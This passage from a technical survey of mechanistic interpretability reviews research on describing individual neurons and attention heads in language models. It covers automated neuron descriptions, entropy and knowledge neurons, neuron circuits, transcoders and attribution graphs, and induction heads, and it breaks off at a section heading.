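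Choi and colleagues compared the automatic descriptions with human ones on 100 random neurons. Four people tried the task, and the one who consistently scored highest, who was one of the researchers, wrote the full set. The automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the automatic description scored higher for 75 of the neurons. The human could see the score and revise, but made only about three attempts per neuron, compared with 25 for the machine. The simulator had also been trained on machine-written descriptions, which may have made it better at using them. When the researchers used an ordinary prompted model as the simulator, the gap narrowed, with averages of 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones.

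The 0.61 figure and the 2023 average of 0.151 come from different tests, so the fourfold difference between them doesn't measure how much descriptions have improved.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Choi and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model described | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Passages in each scoring set | 5 strongest, 5 random | 20 strongest, 5 random |
| Simulator | GPT-4, prompted | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned |
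| Neurons behind the average | The whole model | 100 random neurons |
| Average score | 0.151 | 0.61 |

Changing only the simulator lowered the score of the same Llama descriptions from 0.61 to 0.38. The text collections also differ, and a newer model's neurons may be easier or harder to describe. Work on SAE features has the same problem. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in description scores to choices made in the pipeline. The Llama descriptions may well be better than OpenAI's, since selecting the best of many guesses clearly helps, but we can't tell by how much from these averages.

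Four-fifths of the Llama scoring passages come from the text that activates the neuron most. Like the 2023 test, this one therefore rarely catches a description that is too broad. Choi and colleagues noticed the consequences when they used the descriptions to investigate the model's mistakes. They found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content. They also found that the neurons contributing most to an answer were often active at moderate levels, and the pipeline had neither written nor tested descriptions for those levels.

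### Neurons with several meanings

A single short description can't be accurate for a polysemantic neuron. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats polysemanticity as common, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that superposition makes neurons unsuitable as units of meaning. Other researchers have kept the neuron as the unit and tried to give each neuron several descriptions.

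*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among several agents, most of them based on GPT-4o. One agent reads the passages that activate the neuron most strongly and writes broad hypotheses. Another splits these hypotheses into single conditions, such as "fires when a comment begins with #". A third groups conditions with similar wording and picks one from each group. The last agent rewrites each selected condition up to five times, using the simulation score as feedback.

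Liu and colleagues applied the method to 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a neuron had between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings on average, depending on the layer, while neurons in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B had between 2.2 and 2.5. They chose the neurons that fire most often, which may have more meanings than a typical neuron. Rewriting raised the scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 compared with the same system without that step, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama. They compare their descriptions with ones made by Transluce's method only through examples, without scores.

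NeuronScope's own examples suggest that it overcounts meanings. Neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama responds to American towns such as Corvallis, Rolla and Pullman. NeuronScope gives it three meanings: the token "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. Each later meaning includes the one before it, so they are one idea at three levels of generality.

For neuron 8893 in the same layer, the agents began with hypotheses about calculation, the start of code comments and faulty code. They split these into 16 conditions, which they then reduced to six descriptions. None of the six concerned calculation, and three concerned the # sign or the start of a comment. One of these three also mentions oddly placed double curly brackets. The pipeline uses these brackets to highlight active tokens, so the agent had probably described the highlighting.

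A neuron with a high automated interpretability score can still have several meanings. *DUNE* (2026) presents another method for splitting neurons and applies it to a small Gemma 3 model. One neuron in that model scored 0.93 before splitting, yet it responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. The method divided it into 24 subunits.

### Splitting a neuron's weights

NeuronScope can only find meanings that appear in the passages it analyzes. Avrahamy and colleagues look for them in a neuron's weights instead, using a method called ROTATE that doesn't require running the model. They multiply a weight vector $w$ by the matrix $U$ that converts the residual stream into token scores. The result, $z = wU$, has one number for each token in the vocabulary. If the weight vector stands for one clear concept, a few related tokens, such as "ride", "riding" and "rides", should have extreme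 values, and the rest should be close to the average.

Kurtosis measures how far a set of numbers has this shape:

$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t=1}^{V}\left(\frac{z_t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4 - 3$$

Here $V$ is the number of tokens, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $z$. The fourth power makes extreme values count heavily, and subtracting 3 gives a normal distribution a kurtosis of zero. Suppose a vocabulary has 100 tokens and a vector raises some of them by the same amount, leaving the others at zero. Raising one token gives a kurtosis of about 95, five gives about 15, and fifty gives −2.

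To check that kurtosis tracks meaning, Avrahamy and colleagues examined neurons that earlier researchers had identified as representing a single concept. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

Most neurons have a lower kurtosis, and ROTATE searches for simpler directions near their weight vectors. It turns $w$ into a new vector $v$ of the same length and adjusts $v$ to minimise

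$$L = -\lambda \log(1 + \text{Kurt}(vU)) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

The first term rewards directions that single out a few tokens. The remaining terms penalise moving away from the original neuron, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting $v$ a *vocabulary channel*. ROTATE then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. Without the hiding step, nearly every search returned the same channel.

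The channels of neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it help explain both its activations and their effect on the output. Its activation is positive on text about negation or polarity, such as a line equating x − y with x + (−y), and negative on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". The neuron is gated, so one input vector controls how strongly it responds and another determines the sign. A channel of the gating vector responds to "until", while the second input vector points away from such text, which makes the activation negative. The output channels show that a positive activation promotes words such as "positive" and "negative", and a negative one promotes words such as "until", "wait" and "wasn't".

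Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons from each of two layers in two models. For each channel, a language model wrote a description, 40 sentences that fitted it and 40 unrelated sentences. They counted a channel as faithful if the neuron's peak activation was, on average, significantly higher for the fitting sentences than for the unrelated ones. As baselines, they used the existing SAE features closest to the neuron's weights, described in two different ways.

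| Share of faithful channels or features | ROTATE | SAE baselines | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.45 and 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.41 and 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.33 and 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.35 and 0.37 | 0.24 |

ROTATE outperforms the baselines in all four layers, but about half of its channels in Gemma fail a fairly lenient test. The test only requires the neuron to respond more on average, so a channel can pass even if many of its 40 fitting sentences don't activate the neuron. The baselines are also at a disadvantage, because they are SAEs trained to reconstruct the residual stream rather than decompose a neuron's weights.

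In a second test, a language model was given a passage that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the matching channel's description out of five. It chose correctly for 49% to 60% of passages, compared with 36% to 49% for the SAE features and 20% by chance. Channels therefore account for many of a neuron's strong activations, but a large share still have no recognisable explanation.

Avrahamy and colleagues described whole neurons by having a language model merge the descriptions of up to 50 channels into a summary of at most 50 words. This stage does use activating text, because the model is given example passages when it describes each channel. They compared the summaries with Transluce's descriptions on 150 Llama neurons. Another language model read a passage that activated the neuron and chose the description that explained it better. The ROTATE summaries won 63% to 69% of the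 comparisons on passages ranked between 100th and 500th by activation. A simpler baseline combined the top passages with the tokens closest to the neuron's weights. The ROTATE summaries roughly tied with this baseline on the 100 strongest passages and did better on weaker ones.

These win rates measure recall more than precision. The judging model was instructed to choose a description if at least one of its themes fitted the passage, and not to penalise it for the others, which favours long lists. For a neuron that fired on "the" in a passage about a cruise ship's dining room, Transluce's description was "proper nouns; context indicating inquiry or explanation". ROTATE's description won. It mentioned "the", along with workplace interactions, code, logins, compass directions and several other themes. Either description would help little in predicting when the neuron would not fire.

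ROTATE also misses roles that have no clear link to particular words, such as tracking a token's position or adjusting the confidence of the model's predictions. Avrahamy and colleagues note both limits. The method needs only about 6.7 GPU-hours for a layer of Llama, so the small number of neurons tested so far is due more to the demands of evaluation than to those of finding channels.

Some of the newest work describes groups of neurons by their effects. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) identifies small groups in Llama-3.1-8B that are necessary and sufficient for particular predictions. A language model is given up to 100 places in text where a group matters, along with the three most likely next tokens before and after the group is removed. It then describes what the group does, what kind of text it acts on and how the prediction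 changes without it. These descriptions include the information about outputs that both complete sets of neuron descriptions lack, but a group's description may not fit any individual neuron in it.

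## Do explained neurons account for what the model does?

Nobody has tested how most neurons with a published description affect the model's output. Researchers have tested a small number, and some of these have clear functions, such as lowering the model's confidence. Explaining a whole behaviour takes many neurons. In 2026, researchers showed that about 200 are enough for a simple grammar task. But much of what we know about how MLP layers compute an answer is about learned features that researchers use in place of neurons.

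### Neurons that recur across models

If the same neuron turns up in several independently trained models, it probably does something useful. Gurnee and colleagues used this idea to find neurons worth studying. They took five versions of GPT-2 medium, each with 98,304 neurons, that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They ran them on 100 million tokens and looked for neurons in different versions that were active on the same text.

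For each neuron $i$ in one model, they found the highest correlation $\rho$ with any neuron $j$ in each of the other four models $m$. They then subtracted the highest correlation $\bar\rho$ that they got after randomly rotating the other model's layers, which mixes the neurons together:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\right)$$

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if this figure exceeded 0.5. Only 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 medium and 4.2% of those in GPT-2 small met this threshold. The researchers took the low share as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a model does.

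The universal neurons usually have simple meanings. Many respond to one word or word fragment. Eighteen of the 26 letters each have a neuron that responds to the letter itself and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it.

Gurnee and colleagues looked at how neurons' output weights change the token scores. After about the middle of the model, they found more and more neurons that raise the scores of a related group of tokens, such as years. Near the very end, neurons that lower the scores of such a group become much more common. Yet these suppressing neurons fire far more often when the next token does belong to the group. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they fire when a year, for example, is plausible but uncertain, and that many imperfect neurons together give a better estimate than one. This part of the work used only weights and activations, not interventions.

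The researchers did intervene on neurons that appear to switch attention heads off. An inactive head often attends to the first token. In GPT-2 medium, the typical head's output from that token is about 19 times smaller than its average output from other tokens. Neuron 3594 in layer 4 pushes one head in the next layer towards this inactive state. When the researchers deleted the neuron's contribution to the head's input, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew.

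*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports a broader test. Setting universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions, while setting all the others to zero changed them very little. The second result is hard to accept without more evidence, because Gurnee and colleagues classed more than 95% of neurons as not universal. It would mean that the model could do without nearly all of its MLP neurons.

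### Neurons that adjust confidence

Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium that had very large weights, which training normally discourages, yet its output had almost no direct effect on any token's score. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the model's predictions became less certain, but the ranking of the correct token hardly changed. They called it an entropy neuron because entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is.

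*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how entropy neurons work. Just before the model computes its token scores, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. An entropy neuron adds a large vector to the stream in a direction that the final matrix maps almost to zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. The added vector makes the stream larger, so the normalisation step divides by a bigger number and all the token scores shrink together.

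Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the neuron halves the scores to 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The tokens stay in the same order, but the probability is spread more evenly among them.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated a neuron and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated the ablation while holding the normalisation divisor at its original value. If the neuron works through normalisation, the second change should be much smaller. They compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small with 100 random neurons from the same model. Ablating the random neurons had about the same effect either way. For the entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They also found entropy neurons in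 several other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

One of the six, neuron 2378 in the last layer, is especially active on repeated text, where a model can become very confident by copying what came next the first time. Stolfo and colleagues built 100 sequences, each a 100-token passage given twice. During the repeat, they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first pass. The entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

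The neuron gets the signal that text is repeating from attention heads. When Stolfo and colleagues forced three heads that detect repeats to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level the first time the text appeared. So a full explanation of this neuron has to include those heads.

They also found *token frequency neurons*, which move the model's predictions towards or away from each token's frequency in the training text. When a model is unsure, its predictions tend to move towards these frequencies. One such neuron in Pythia 410M unexpectedly brings the predictions closer to the frequencies by suppressing common tokens, probably because the model otherwise predicts those tokens more often than they occur.

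These are among the best-supported explanations of individual neurons, because each includes a mechanism and a test that could have failed. They cover very few neurons, most of them in the last layer, where a neuron can affect the output only through the normalisation step and the final matrix. An earlier neuron can also act through every layer after it, which makes its role much harder to isolate.

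### Do some neurons store facts?

A more ambitious claim is that particular neurons hold particular facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for them in BERT, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. They scored each neuron by gradually raising its activation from zero to its actual value $\bar w$ and adding up the effect on $P$, the probability of the right answer:

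$$\text{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

The score is thus how much the answer's probability would fall if the neuron were zero. For each fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly across many differently worded prompts. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while facts of different types shared almost none.

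Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen simply for being highly active lowered that probability by only 1.5%. This comparison is partly circular, since the method selects knowledge neurons by how much the answer depends on them. Their activation on new text is more independent evidence. It averaged 0.485 on web sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the first part.

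In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar, where it worked just as well. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "several" less likely and most singular words more likely. It also made "scattered" less likely. That word can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but appears more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

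The effects were also too small to change most answers. Zeroing the grammar neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests on two other models in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer 1.7% to 47.9% of the time. A 29% drop might lower the probability of "Dublin" from 0.60 to 0.43, and "Dublin" could easily still be the model's first choice.

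Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a stronger method that changes an MLP layer's weights. After a ROME edit, the model nearly always gave the new answer on the edited prompt, but the change did not carry over to equivalent statements. After they edited GPT-2 XL to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", it still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. When they edited it to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

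Dai and colleagues did find neurons that affect factual answers, and the critique doesn't contradict that. But it undermines the idea that those neurons store the facts. If a neuron stored the fact that Ottawa is Canada's capital, changing that neuron should affect every way of stating the fact. A few neurons that each slightly affect one wording can't explain how the model recalls a fact.

### A circuit of about 200 neurons

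Arora and colleagues measured how many neurons it takes to account for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. In this task, the model must continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the circuit and 40 to test it. The two sentences in a pair differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.

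Earlier circuit research had suggested that neurons were a poor unit for this purpose because the circuits came out very large. Arora and colleagues argue that this research mistakenly treated the entries of the MLP layer's output vector as the neurons. An MLP layer in this model computes 14,336 neuron activations, then compresses them through a matrix called the down-projection into an output vector of 4,096 numbers. The entries of that vector lack the privileged basis that gives neurons a chance of being meaningful. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before the down-projection instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

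They also changed how they chose the neurons. The usual method, integrated gradients, approximates an integral like the one Dai and colleagues used, and needed ten backward passes through the model. They replaced it with RelP, which needs one. For a neuron with activation $v$, a sentence $x$ and its partner $x'$, the score is

$$\text{score} = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

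where $m$ is the lead of the right verb over the wrong one. If a neuron's activation is 2 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the lead of "are" over "is", its score is 0.45. To make the derivative reliable, RelP treats the model's main nonlinear steps as fixed, including the attention patterns.

The circuit reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness with roughly the 200 highest-scoring neurons. (A neuron used at two positions in the sentence counts as two.) The circuit was as small as those built from SAE features. Neurons also came close to SAE features in two Gemma 2 models.

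The result is strong evidence that neurons can be a compact unit, but it covers only part of the model. The circuit contains only neurons and depends on the attention heads to carry the subject's number to the verb. RelP does not count a neuron's effect on where a head attends. The final tests use the original model, with its attention patterns free to change, so they show that the chosen neurons are sufficient, but they don't explain those patterns.

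A list of neurons also doesn't explain how they work together. Arora and colleagues looked for the connections that matter among the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that circuits like this contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 questions that require an intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Their method picked out 257 neurons for this question. Using Choi and colleagues' descriptions, they selected 23 with especially relevant meanings and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

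They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's first choice of answer for five of the six groups, all except the "state" group. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. In the "say a capital" group, one neuron in layer 23 is described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Changing that neuron's activation alone could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of the 50 questions.

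Here the descriptions helped researchers find neurons that mattered, unlike in Huang and colleagues' earlier test on GPT-2 XL. However, people chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions fitted the expected reasoning, and the account leaves out the other 234. The researchers also chose a factor for each group, so the experiment shows how the neurons can affect the answer more clearly than how much they normally contribute to it.

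The same descriptions were much less useful for arithmetic. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons that contributed to the answer only when it ended in a particular digit. They found at least one for every digit. A neuron in layer 21 separates sums ending in 1 from all others almost perfectly, but its description is about the word "and" before lists. Another, for sums ending in 7, has a description about years in texts on US presidents and history, although the example years, 2017 and 1797, both end in 7. A reasonable description can therefore leave out a calculation that the neuron contributes to. This may be because addition problems are rare in the strongly activating text on which the descriptions are based.

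### Replacing neurons with learned features

Many researchers expect superposition, so they study SAE or transcoder features instead of neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) took this approach furthest. They trained *cross-layer transcoders* on a small 18-layer model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature in these transcoders reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder had 30 million features.

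They used these features to draw *attribution graphs*, which trace how a model arrives at its next token on one prompt. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, its effect on a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined strength of the direct paths between them. The effects arriving at a feature add up to its total input, so one can trace the answer backwards to the words of the prompt. Like RelP, the method holds attention patterns fixed. A typical graph is far too large to read. The researchers cut it down to the most influential features, usually a tenth of the original number, and then grouped similar ones by hand.

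Researchers studied how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, others estimate the size of the answer, and the two results combine to give 95. The researchers checked this by reversing the sign of features' activations. When they reversed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 but kept the same tens digit. Reversing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, as if the model had added 6 and 6, but it answered 91.

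Other graphs showed similar parallel paths. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path in the small model led from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another led from Michael Jordan to basketball. Suppressing either path greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but had much less effect on the other path.

The main objection to this approach is that a transcoder is a different network from the one researchers want to understand. The normalised error between its output and the real MLP outputs was 11.5% in the small model and 21.7% in Haiku. When researchers replaced all the small model's MLP layers with its largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, which excluded easy prompts where the original model was more than 80% confident. Attribution graphs avoid this problem by adding the missing part back as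 "error" terms, but nothing in the graph explains where the errors come from.

A transcoder can also produce the right output through a different mechanism from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the original model and its stand-in and compared the results. One layer later, the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In one of their examples, features for Copenhagen and Denmark activate each other in turn over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder merges these repeated steps into a few early features. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it shows the wrong mechanism if the original model does use the repeated steps.

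The argument for features is that they are often easier to understand than neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features clearly outperformed neurons on two automated measures of interpretability, even when they counted only a neuron's stronger activations. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison was unfair to neurons in the graphs themselves, because Ameisen and colleagues chose neurons by how active they were and not by how much they affected the answer. The objection is reasonable about circuit size, but choosing neurons differently doesn't make them easier to read. The misleading descriptions of the addition neurons suggest that features are still easier to read.

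### How much of the progress is about neurons?

Much of what people call progress on neurons is progress on these replacements. In 2025, the most detailed accounts of MLP layers carrying out several steps in a row came from attribution graphs, whose units are transcoder features. Intervening on these features changes the original model's answers in roughly the predicted way, so the graphs provide some evidence about the layer as a whole, but they don't show what any given neuron does.

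Arora and colleagues found counterparts of the features that Anthropic's researchers had reported for state capitals and addition. They found them among the neurons of a different model, without training a replacement for those neurons. So neurons can support a similar account of at least these tasks. But the tasks are few and simple, and both approaches rely on people to pick out the parts of a large graph that make sense.

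Neither approach reverse-engineers an entire MLP layer, which has been difficult even in tiny networks. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024), a collection of informal research notes, describes attempts to understand networks that recognise handwritten digits. Without a hidden layer, such a network is easy to explain, because each pixel counts for or against each digit. With one hidden layer, its neurons "appear inscrutable", and the researchers knew of no account of how it works. They report similarly little success with MLP layers in other small networks trained on real data, although the field had explained parts of a larger image classifier and of a one-layer transformer.

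The researchers also trained sparse dictionaries on digit networks with 16 to 64 neurons per layer. Many of the resulting features looked like templates for different ways of drawing a digit. But the dictionaries reproduced the activations accurately only when they had about as many features as there were training images, or when many features were active at once. The researchers couldn't tell whether the network used the templates or the dictionary had just grouped similar images. They suggested that superposition might explain the difficulty, or that very small networks may not learn clean concepts.

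## Which attention heads have been explained one at a time?

Until about 2022, researchers understood attention heads better than neurons. By 2019, they had found heads that follow grammatical relations, and by 2021 they could explain step by step how two heads work together to continue a repeated phrase. The most complete account covers one head in GPT-2 small. But researchers found most of these heads by studying one task at a time, so the name they gave a head may describe only part of what it does.

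### Heads that follow grammar

An attention weight links two words, so it looks easier to interpret than a neuron's activation. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues examined the attention patterns of all 144 heads in BERT. For each word in a set of Wall Street Journal sentences, they checked whether the word a head attended to most was the right grammatical partner. They compared the heads with a baseline that always picked the word at a fixed distance, such as the next one.

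| Relation | Best head | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun ("the" and "cat") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun and the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Some heads clearly specialise, but no single head can parse a sentence. A small classifier that combined the attention of all the heads with word vectors found the correct grammatical parent (the word that a given word depends on) for 77% of words.

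In the direct-object head, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to a marker that BERT places between texts. Over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to this marker, and small changes to that attention barely affect BERT's predictions. Clark and colleagues suggest that heads attend to the marker when their function doesn't apply.

A head can match a grammatical relation without the model using that head. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) tested which heads matter by removing heads from translation models. They studied the 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, and found three roles. Positional heads nearly always attend to a neighbouring word. Syntactic heads follow relations such as subject and verb. One head in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence.

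Voita and colleagues then gave each head a gate that could switch it off, penalised the model for every open gate, and continued training. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered English–Russian translation quality by only 0.15 points on the 100-point BLEU scale. Heads with clear positional and syntactic roles were the last to be removed, so translation depended on them most. A later review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), wrongly describes the positional heads as among the least important. The removed heads may still have been useful in the original model, because the encoder kept training and the remaining heads could have taken over their functions.

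### The dispute over attention weights

In the same year, researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that the weights usually don't. They mainly studied models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries a running state. They reasoned that if attention explained the predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

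Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not reliably match other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights did not reliably change the prediction. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was only about 0.37. For one negative review, the network attended strongly to the word "waste", but they constructed a different set of weights that favoured "was" and got almost exactly the same prediction.

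In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

They proposed several tests. One replaced the learned weights with equal weights on every word. On two news datasets this made almost no difference, so attention had little to explain there. Another gave a network's attention weights to a simpler model that looks at each word in isolation. When the task was to identify diabetes patients from hospital notes, this model's F1 score depended heavily on the weights:

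| Weights given to the simpler model | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 |
| Taken from the recurrent network | 0.753 |
| Taken from a network trained to attend differently | 0.503 |

The recurrent network's weights evidently contained information about which words mattered, and the alternative weights had lost much of it. The alternative weights also did worse on two of the other three datasets, but did equally well at classifying types of anaemia.

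These experiments concern one attention layer in a recurrent network, so they don't settle what a transformer's heads do. Jain and Wallace found much closer agreement between attention and importance in simpler networks that process each word separately. In a recurrent network, the state at "was" already contains information about the words around it, which probably explains why attending to it can work just as well.

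The same problem arises in transformers, because the residual stream at one position contains information that earlier heads brought from other positions. An attention weight also doesn't show whether later layers use what the head copies. For example, in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a language model is told not to use a certain word. In the conditions that produced most of the failures, average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed.

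### Models made only of attention

In their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues went beyond attention patterns and worked out from the weights what small transformers compute. To make this possible, they left out the MLP layers, partly because they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far". They called the omission a major weakness of their work. They expected that further progress would require neurons with individual meanings, "which we've had limited success finding". They could explain much more about heads than about neurons.

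In a model with one attention layer and no MLP layer, the token scores are a simple sum. Let $e_j$ be the vector for the token at position $j$, and $W_U$ the final matrix that produces the scores. Leaving aside normalisation and position vectors,

$$\text{scores}_i = W_U e_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_{OV}\, e_j$$

The first term predicts the next token from the current one alone, for example "Obama" after "Barack". Each head $h$ then adds an effect that depends on an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. If "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", for instance, a head can raise the score of "mind".

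This structure also predicts a particular kind of mistake. The QK circuit compares only the earlier and current tokens, and the OV circuit links only the earlier and next tokens. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found these errors in the weights.

In one of the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, meaning that they raised the score of the token they attended to. But each head's full table of effects on the output has about 2.5 billion entries. The researchers compared their understanding to knowing how to query a large database, because they knew how the model worked but nobody could keep all of its contents in mind.

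### Induction heads

A model with two attention layers can look up what followed a word the last time it appeared. The head that does this is called an induction head, and it depends on another head in an earlier layer.

Suppose the text is "blue lamp seven blue" and the model has to predict the next token. The earlier head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token into the residual stream. The position of "lamp" now also contains information about the previous token, "blue". At the second "blue", the induction head forms a query for "blue" and compares it with this information about previous tokens.

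| | "blue" | "lamp" | "seven" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token, copied by the earlier head | none | blue | lamp | seven |
| Matches the query "blue"? | no | yes | no | no |

The induction head therefore attends to "lamp", and its OV circuit raises the score of "lamp". If there is no match, the head attends to the first token and has little effect.

The important part of the induction head's attention score is

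$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{e_i^\top\, W_{QK}\, W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\, e_{j-1}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}$ belongs to the earlier head. The score is high when the current token is the same as the token *before* position $j$. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the induction head builds its keys from another head's output. A head can also use earlier heads' outputs in its queries or values, but in the two-layer model they studied, only the keys did so to a significant extent.

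In a test on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary knowledge of language is no help, the heads still attended where the explanation predicted. The weights also fit the explanation, since the combined matrix in the score formula mostly matched tokens with themselves and the OV circuits mostly copied tokens.

Induction heads also help clarify the 2019 dispute. The attention pattern correctly shows that the prediction of "lamp" comes from the earlier "lamp". But the pattern alone doesn't show why the head attended there, because that depends on information another head moved.

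Tracing weights like this is much harder in large models with MLP layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. When a token appears again, the head must attend to the token that followed it last time and raise that token's score. The paper reports heads that meet this definition in models of many sizes.

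Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They tracked 34 models through training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. In-context learning improved suddenly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads could form earlier or later, the timing of the improvement shifted too. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, they rated their evidence as medium and mainly correlational. How induction heads work is therefore better established than how much they contribute to in-context learning in the models people use.

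### Induction on rhymes

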